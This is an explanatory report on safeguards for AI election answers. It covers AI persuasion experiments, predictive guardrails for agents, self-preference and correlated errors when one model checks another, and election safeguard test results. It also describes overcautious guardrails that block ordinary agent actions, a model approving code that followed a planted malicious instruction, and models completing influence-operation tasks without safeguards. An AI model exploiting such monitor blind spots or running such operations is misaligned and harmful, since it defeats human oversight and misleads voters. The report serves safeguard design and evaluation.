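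Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Among participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the standard versions of the chatbots raised Mark Carney's share by 5.0 points and Pierre Poilievre's by 7.2.

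The effects on turnout were less consistent. In the United States, people who talked to a chatbot promoting the candidate they supported rated their likelihood of voting 2 to 3 points higher afterwards. In Canada, the main comparisons showed no clear effect. In Poland, the chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters say they were more likely to vote, but the chatbot for his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, had no detectable effect on Nawrocki's supporters. A model trained on the American turnout data would have wrongly predicted an increase among Nawrocki's supporters.

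Even a small difference between such estimates can change which candidate a guard predicts will win. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 10,000 voters a month before an election, a third of its effect lasts until the vote, and everyone then votes as they said they would. The candidate would gain between 47 and 71 votes by the American figures, and between 166 and 240 by the Canadian ones. If the candidate needs 100 more votes to win, a guard would predict defeat if it relied on the American study and victory if it relied on the Canadian one.

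The assumption that people vote as they say they will is also doubtful. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not occur in real political environments. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many opposing messages and can ignore any of them. They say a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

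The best evidence that AI persuasion can change behaviour comes from a charity appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Talking to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

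Giving away part of a small bonus straight after a conversation is real behaviour, but it is much easier than going to a polling station weeks later. Earlier research that the team cites found that an AI conversation's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A guard therefore can't use a fixed rate to convert a predicted change of opinion into a predicted number of votes.

### Persuasive answers and accurate answers

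The *Science* study also tested how accurate the models' factual claims were. The researchers had a model with web search rate the 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate.

The most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Those told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for those simply told to be persuasive. But with the facts-and-evidence instructions, only 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

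The evidence suggests that the false claims did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be mostly a by-product of making many claims quickly.

The 2026 experiments support this explanation. The AI models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12 claims, and its effect fell by 4.2 points to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

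A text-reading guard with good sources could therefore remove the false claims from a political answer and leave most of its persuasive effect. Removing them would still be worthwhile because it would keep people from being misled. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. If that holds, even a perfectly accurate fact-checking guard would block more drafts supporting right-leaning candidates.

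A guard model that forecasts an answer's effect on voters, if instructed to prevent large shifts in opinion, would tend to block long answers full of factual claims, including accurate ones, and release short, vague ones.

### Can a model predict which answer will persuade?

The *Science* study included something close to a forecasting guard, but the researchers used it to increase persuasion. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

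With two of Meta's open Llama models, selecting drafts by their predicted effect raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6, which is evidence that the predictions had some value. With commercial models, the gain was only 0.6 points on a baseline of 9.8, and one of the two experiments found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar to offer much choice.

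So a model can learn to predict, better than chance, which of several replies will be more persuasive. This is encouraging for forecasting guards, but their task is harder. To choose among 12 drafts, the predictor only had to rank them roughly. A guard using the log-odds rule must estimate how large an answer's effect is compared with giving no answer. The predictor also learned from opinions that people reported straight after talking to the chatbot, so it predicts those opinions, not votes.

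A campaign that obtained a guard good at predicting persuasion could misuse it by scoring a dozen drafts of each message and sending the one with the highest predicted effect. In the experiment, this method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

Some general patterns could help a guard make rough forecasts. In the 2026 experiments, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups, which included both people and AI models. But this relationship is between averages over hundreds of conversations, so it doesn't show that a guard could predict one reader's response by counting the claims in one answer.

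The pattern also does not hold for every model. Telling models to support their arguments with facts worked best in the *Science* study, but Chen and colleagues got opposite results from different models when they used the same instruction.

| Model | Shift with a plain instruction to persuade | Shift with an instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
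| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

The individual estimates are fairly uncertain, but GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the factual instruction in the team's earlier experiment. Across almost 4,800 conversations, persuasion was strongly associated with suggesting actions outside the chat, such as signing a petition, but had no clear association with citing sources and numbers. A guardrail model that had learned in 2025 that persuasion comes from facts would probably have misjudged GPT-5 a few months later.

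Updates to a single model can also make old forecasts wrong. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, since the two versions were about the same size. An owner who replaced the answering model would therefore have to retest the guard's forecasts.

Tailoring messages to their readers seems to make less difference than many people expect. Across the *Science* experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A guard checking the 200 messages to undecided voters should therefore not assume that tailoring makes them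 much more effective. Tailoring may still matter because it can help 200 messages from one person look like the work of 200 people.

The same text can also have different effects depending on what readers have heard about the chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

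### Predictive guardrails for AI agents

Developers have made more progress with guardrails that forecast the consequences of an AI agent's actions. Such a guardrail uses a predictor, often called a world model, to estimate what a proposed action would do. If the predicted result would break a safety rule, the guardrail can warn the agent or block the action and ask for another.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, describe several of these systems. SafePred predicts risks from written safety policies, and uses the predictions to intervene in single steps and to change the plan for the whole task. JANUS trains a model to anticipate risks and judge safety at the same time, and rewards predictions that help it reach the right judgement. Tests of such systems had mostly measured whether the agent behaved more safely, without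 establishing whether accurate forecasts caused the improvement.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, obtained good results by training a guardrail on outcomes. Their method starts from a margin *ℓ*, the distance between the present state of the world and a failure. For a shopping agent, this could be the amount by which the user's bank balance exceeds their monthly living costs. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

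*V* = max over possible ways of acting of (min over time of *ℓ*)

If *V* is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent an eventual failure. The guardrail learns by trial and error in a simulator to estimate the corresponding value for each proposed action. If the estimate is zero or less, the guardrail replaces the action with a safer one that it has also learned.

The researchers tested the guardrail in simulated driving, online shopping and advice to a driver. In all three, it detected danger more accurately than guards trained on labelled text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Advising a driver is closest to a chatbot's work, because the agent's words cause harm only through what a person does after reading them.

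### What the 2026 diagnosis found

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested how predictions affect an agent's behaviour. They ran four acting models on office-like digital tasks, with limits on tools, data and information sharing, and on simulated household tasks. They compared each model's behaviour without predictions, with a predictor it could choose to consult, and with a compulsory check that could block its actions. In the main tests, the same model served as actor and predictor.

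The table gives the scores, from 0 to 100, on the digital tasks. Safety means staying within the task's limits, and completion means doing what the task required.

| Acting model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional advice | Safety, compulsory checks | Completion, no prediction | Completion, compulsory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
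| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Compulsory checks made all four models safer on these tasks, but task completion fell slightly for two of them and more for the other two. Optional advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The models consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

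The household results were worse. With compulsory checks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models, including from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM.

The checks also greatly increased token use. A digital task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with compulsory checks, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took about 3.2 times as many. Much of the increase came from repeating the task's history for every prediction and asking the agent to revise blocked actions. A chatbot that writes one answer would have less history to repeat, so checks might increase its token use by less.

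The researchers then tested the forecasts separately, using seven prediction models and recordings of earlier tasks. Each model received the task up to a certain point and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead for digital tasks, counting the proposed action, and up to three for household tasks.

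Several predictors caught noticeably fewer violations when predicting beyond the proposed action, and they were worse at identifying which rule the agent would break. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions were safe, so a predictor could miss many dangerous actions and still be right most of the time. The decline was not steady for every model, and one predictor's recall held up comparatively well.

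The predictors had the task's history, and in some tests the full list of rules, yet several had trouble predicting a few actions ahead. Forecasting an answer's effect on a vote is probably harder, because the effect may come weeks later, after the reader has talked to other people and seen many other messages.

### Why the agents became safer

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions to test whether the agents were using them. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with unrelated text. In another, they inverted the whole prediction, so that the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and vice versa. They also replaced the prediction with a real trial of the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the digital environment. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

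| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

A high safety score doesn't prove that a guardrail can foresee an action's effects. The guardrail with inverted predictions had the highest safety score, probably because it blocked so many ordinary actions that the agent got very little done and had few chances to break rules. Gemini's result was even more extreme, with a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

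The result for irrelevant explanations is harder to interpret because this version kept the predictor's original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the right actions. Zhao and colleagues take the result as evidence that the agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. The test shows that Qwen didn't need a relevant explanation to become safer, but the forecast itself may still have been useful. GLM also scored higher on safety with irrelevant explanations than with normal ones, but Gemini scored lower.

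Inactivity can't explain all of the safety gain either, since with normal predictions Qwen gained 8.3 points in safety and lost only 1.2 in completion. Some of this gain may have come from correct warnings, and some from making the agent think again, regardless of the warning's content. A guardrail that blocked actions at random, but equally often, would help separate the two explanations. If it produced a similar gain, that would mean the forecasts contributed little.

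The sandbox result suggests that better forecasts of single actions would not be enough. The guardrail had the actual result of each proposed action, yet Qwen was no safer than when the guardrail used ordinary predictions. A trial can show that one action is harmless without revealing that a later one will break a rule.

One household task shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent again proposed pouring the water. The predictor then estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the task failed its safety check.

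These findings give reason to doubt that a guardrail will work just because it makes forecasts, but they don't refute SafePred or JANUS. The experiments used SafePred's method of checking and revising actions but didn't reproduce its original tests. They also didn't include JANUS's specially trained predictor, which might forecast later risks better than the seven models tested. Pandya and colleagues' results suggest that training on outcomes helps when a simulator can supply enough of them.

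### Why elections are harder to learn from

All of these guardrails deal with agents' actions in software, simulated homes or simulated traffic, not with public opinion. Researchers can crash a simulated car thousands of times and record what led to each crash, but they can't rerun an election this way.

Surveys are a partial substitute. The *Science* team collected enough conversations to train a useful predictor of immediate changes of opinion, and a company with millions of users could collect more. But votes are secret, so researchers can't check how each participant voted. Even if they could, the effects of ordinary answers would be very hard to measure. In a close two-way race, a randomised experiment needs roughly 4/*δ*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *δ* in a candidate's share of the vote. Detecting a change of two percentage points takes about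 10,000 people per group. Detecting a change of a tenth of a point, which might be more than a single answer causes, takes about 4 million.

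## Is a second copy of the same model an independent check?

GOV.UK Chat used the same model to write its answers and to check them. This is convenient because the operator has only one supplier and one model to maintain. Its safety depends on how often the guard misses the answering model's violations. A second instance catches some of them, but in several experiments models judged their own mistakes more leniently than other models' mistakes. Guards from other developers tend to be somewhat more independent, though models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

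### Why a second instance can help

The two copies are identical but do different jobs. The answering model has to work out what the user wants, find the facts and write a readable reply, while the guard only has to check the finished reply. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of checking on long tasks, gives similar reasons why a model can catch its own errors. The checker can concentrate on particular claims and look up evidence that the model didn't consult on its first attempt.

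Checking an answer in a new conversation also removes a source of leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models saw each item either as text from a user in a new conversation or as something they had just produced, and they often rated it more favourably when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked after taking that action itself.

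Telling a model that it had written the text had little effect by itself. The leniency came mainly from the layout of the conversation, so an operator can avoid much of it by sending the draft to a fresh instance instead of asking the instance that wrote it whether it is sure.

Reviewing in a fresh session does not always help much. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

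### Why it can miss the same violations

A new conversation doesn't give the guard new knowledge, so a second copy of the model may approve an outdated voting rule that the first copy stated.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure with six fairly small models that answered questions about medical images. A fresh instance of the same model then judged each answer, and on average it accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

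A fresh instance that answered the question without seeing the first attempt still gave the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time, so seeing the wrong answer was not the main problem. The percentages may be quite different for text about elections, but a missing fact would cause the same problem there.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much more accurate the answers would be if a user kept only those the checker accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another model family (a line of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Strong reasoning models gained very little from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from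 one such family.

The kind of problem also mattered. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Questions about polling hours and postal deadlines mostly require recall, so a guardrail model without an official source is least effective on them.

A guard that shares the answering model's political leaning could similarly fail to enforce a rule against partisan answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven of them fell between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but not by a statistically significant margin. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also found left-leaning or centrist tendencies in leading models. If an answering model describes a tax plan in one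 side's vocabulary, a guard with the same leaning may pass it as neutral. Using another supplier's model as the guard would often not help, because most of the alternatives lean the same way.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an owner tests both models on a set of hard cases. The answering model violates the policy on 10% of them, and the guard would approve a violation on 10%. If the failures are independent, the guard approves a violating answer in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the cases.

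If the failures tend to occur together, more violations get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows the result for other correlations.

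| Correlation | Violating answers released per 1,000 hard cases | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

A guard's recall can therefore be much higher in a test than in use. An owner who tested this guard on violations unrelated to the answering model's weaknesses would expect it to catch 90% of violations. At a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 45% of those the answering model actually produces. A fairly simple remedy is to test the guard on drafts from the model it will check.

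### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates can't be used as *ρ* in the formula above, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

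Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed with each other more often, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. A different brand name doesn't prove that a model is different. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement connects the two.

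In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered 8,707 exam questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

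More recent measurements suggest that changing the model family helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 current models from nine families. On a set of mostly easy questions, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, a task closer to a guard's work. They used small classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, the two middle values in the table above. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the shares were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across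 them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related.

In the earlier example, the formula gives 42 violating answers released per 1,000 at a correlation of 0.36, and 33 at a correlation of 0.26. But if the guard from the other family has a blind spot on 15% of cases instead of 10%, the number rises to 43, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

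### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may also be lenient towards its own style, apart from any gap in its knowledge. This is hard to measure because a good model may be right to prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't help, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the models' names.

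Written criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judge models favored their own text even when grading against detailed scoring guides, and that the bias was stronger when they identified the text as their own.

Not every model favors its own replies. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which scored chatbots' psychological safety, Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same replies 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude scored their own replies slightly lower than the other judges did.

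Most of these experiments involve ranking or scoring, but a guard has to decide whether an answer breaks a rule, and the evidence on that kind of decision is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no such bias in judgments of harmful mental-health replies, but its two judges agreed so poorly overall that a modest bias would have been easy to miss.

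Using a more capable model may not solve the problem. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that larger models were better judges overall, but that their accuracy fell more sharply when their own answer was wrong.

### Using another developer's model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of using a second developer's model. It uses the same 150 planted errors, in documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a substantial gain for the same number of model calls. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

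Using a weaker model from another developer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0%, below the 28.6% for a fresh review by Claude. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 also could not identify errors in stronger models' answers.

Song's experiment could understate the value of a different model. Claude planted the errors deliberately, but a different model should be most useful for catching mistakes that Claude made without noticing. The results are also uncertain because an automatic program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

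An outside model adds errors of its own. About 7% of the outside reviewers' false alarms were claims that a Claude-specific feature or tool didn't exist. A guard model with older training data than the answering model might similarly reject an answer that correctly names a new polling place. The operator would also have to send users' political questions to a second company, or run an open model itself.

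Choosing a guard with different training data is sensible, but none of these studies varied the training data alone. An owner can measure how often two candidate models fail on the same election questions, which is more informative than comparing who made them.

### Giving the guard different information

For factual rules, giving the checker better information probably helps more than switching to a different model. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this using the same model throughout. When a fresh attempt at the question disagreed with an answer the checker had accepted, they reduced the disagreement to one small visual question. Another fresh instance looked at the image and answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its response decided the verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

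An election guard could work similarly. It would turn the draft about postal votes into the question "Does Alder County go by the postmark or the date of arrival?" A fresh instance would then answer from the official page without seeing the draft. This requires several model calls and a reliable source.

Gorbett and colleagues use a simpler check that needs no source. They give the models a claim and its opposite separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written verdicts. It can't expose a model that consistently accepts the old postal rule and rejects the new one.

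### Adding more guards

A panel of models provides fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the relationship between short pieces of text, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, or about 2.2 for this panel. On three sets of 1,000 items, the panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member once, and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate on the other two. Even when all nine models agreed on an item in the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time.

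Panels sometimes do better than this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge.

A guardrail can block an answer whenever any guard flags it, instead of following the majority. A violation then gets through only if every guard misses it, but the guardrail also blocks more acceptable answers. Two guards that each wrongly block 5% of acceptable answers would together block up to 10%, and every answer would need two checks.

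### Asking a person

Having people review only the cases where two guards disagree reduces the reviewers' workload, but they never see the violations that both guards miss. Suppose each guard misses 10% of violations and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The guards then disagree on 9% of violations and both miss 5.5%, so even perfect reviewers would only reduce the misses from 10% to 5.5%.

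*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a real example of the same problem. Three models classified students' difficulties in 100 maths tutoring items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.76 to 0.78 for agreement with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for agreement with the human consensus. Many of their shared errors would never have reached a reviewer.

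Another way to choose cases is to predict when a single guard is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for content moderation. This model uses the moderating model's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it reports missing evidence or an unclear policy. They report that their method balances accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty.

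In their experiments, a human review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so review was worthwhile only when the guard was more likely wrong than right. The harm from sending a false voting deadline to thousands of people could far outweigh a few minutes of an election official's time, so review would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of error. But a guard can report high confidence and still be wrong about a rule that has changed, so the official should also check a random sample of the answers that every guard approved.

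## How often do election safeguards make mistakes?

Nobody appears to have published the recall or false positive rate of an output guardrail on election answers. Companies and outside groups ran many election tests in 2026, but they scored the final output of a model or chatbot, regardless of which safeguard was responsible for it. In those tests, models usually refused plain requests for deceptive text, image generators often produced fake election scenes, and roughly one in eight answers about voting rules was outdated or wrong.

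### Requests for misuse

In April 2026, Anthropic tested two Claude models on 600 election prompts that reflect how people talk to Claude. Half of the prompts were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 99.8% of them, failing on about one.

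The models did less well in simulated influence operations, in which a user works through the steps of a deceptive campaign over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. A failure rate of 6% to 10% is a weakness because someone running 200 fake accounts can start another conversation.

These figures all measure the model's responses, and none measures an output guardrail separately. Anthropic says its deployed models have additional monitoring and standing instructions, so the product may perform better than the model did in these tests.

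Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation with no human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Together, the protections clearly made the models much less likely to carry out these tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a guard model.

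The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested several companies' products between February and August 2026. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false election claims, even under pressure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, got a similar result in June. The six models it tested refuted 91% of false or misleading claims in English and endorsed 4 of 300.

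Safeguards did much worse on pictures, audio and video. Every tool the Brennan Center tried produced convincing fakes, including a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. A tool failed if it produced even one convincing fake, so this result isn't an error rate.

The Center repeated the image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements. Ahmed credits OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now consistently answered such requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. A good result in spring is therefore weak evidence of how the same product will behave in the week of an autumn election.

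Some tools produced most of the scene but left out the incriminating detail. Testers have to decide whether to count this as a refusal. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, because the missing detail is easy to add.

Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated images, including their own. This matters less for an output guardrail, because an operator can tell without a model which images came from its own generator.

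### Questions about voting

ISD also asked its six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the 1,800 answers with official sources. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. Sonnet 4.6 had scored almost perfectly in Anthropic's test two months earlier. The results are compatible because Anthropic scored whether Claude complied with legitimate requests, so an answer that complied but gave the wrong deadline could presumably pass.

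The ISD researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the national error rate is probably lower. They also asked each question only once, but a model may answer differently if asked again.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test of seven chatbots and search tools, which collected 151,872 answers across 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October's data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*), and 5.9% of answers had an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

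Other tests have produced higher figures, partly because they counted more things as errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time.

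Four of five chatbots also gave NPR, which published McQue's report, lists of candidates to vote for. Whether this is a mistake depends on the policy of each chatbot's owner.

The invented policy for Alder County forbids answers that contradict the official page, so a guard applying it would pass an answer that leaves out the deadline. In ISD's results, about a sixth of the English answers had similar gaps.

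The models also shared mistakes. Five of the six gave an outdated Arizona deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a ballot. All six gave an outdated answer in at least one language about Pennsylvania postal ballots with a missing or incorrect date. A guardrail model from another company would probably have approved these answers unless someone had given it the current rules.

Narrow questions got more complete answers than broad ones. ISD asked directly about a Utah rule that voters write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, and 10 of 12 answers explained that officials can check the signature instead. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the alternative. This somewhat supports having a guard turn a draft into specific questions and check them one at a time.

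Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. In Anthropic's April tests, its two models answered 8% and 5% of more than 600 questions about the midterms without searching the web. A guardrail could send back any voting answer that cites no source for another attempt, without judging whether the answer is true.

### Was the safeguard switched on?

Companies often object that outside testers used a developer interface, which lets software send questions directly to a model, rather than the app that voters use. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version. Google objected similarly to a test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, and said that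 Gemini's website had consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

The objection is reasonable because ISD used developer interfaces for five of its six models, and it warns that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer product. But if Claude's results on the web were comparable, any safeguards active there caught few of these factual errors.

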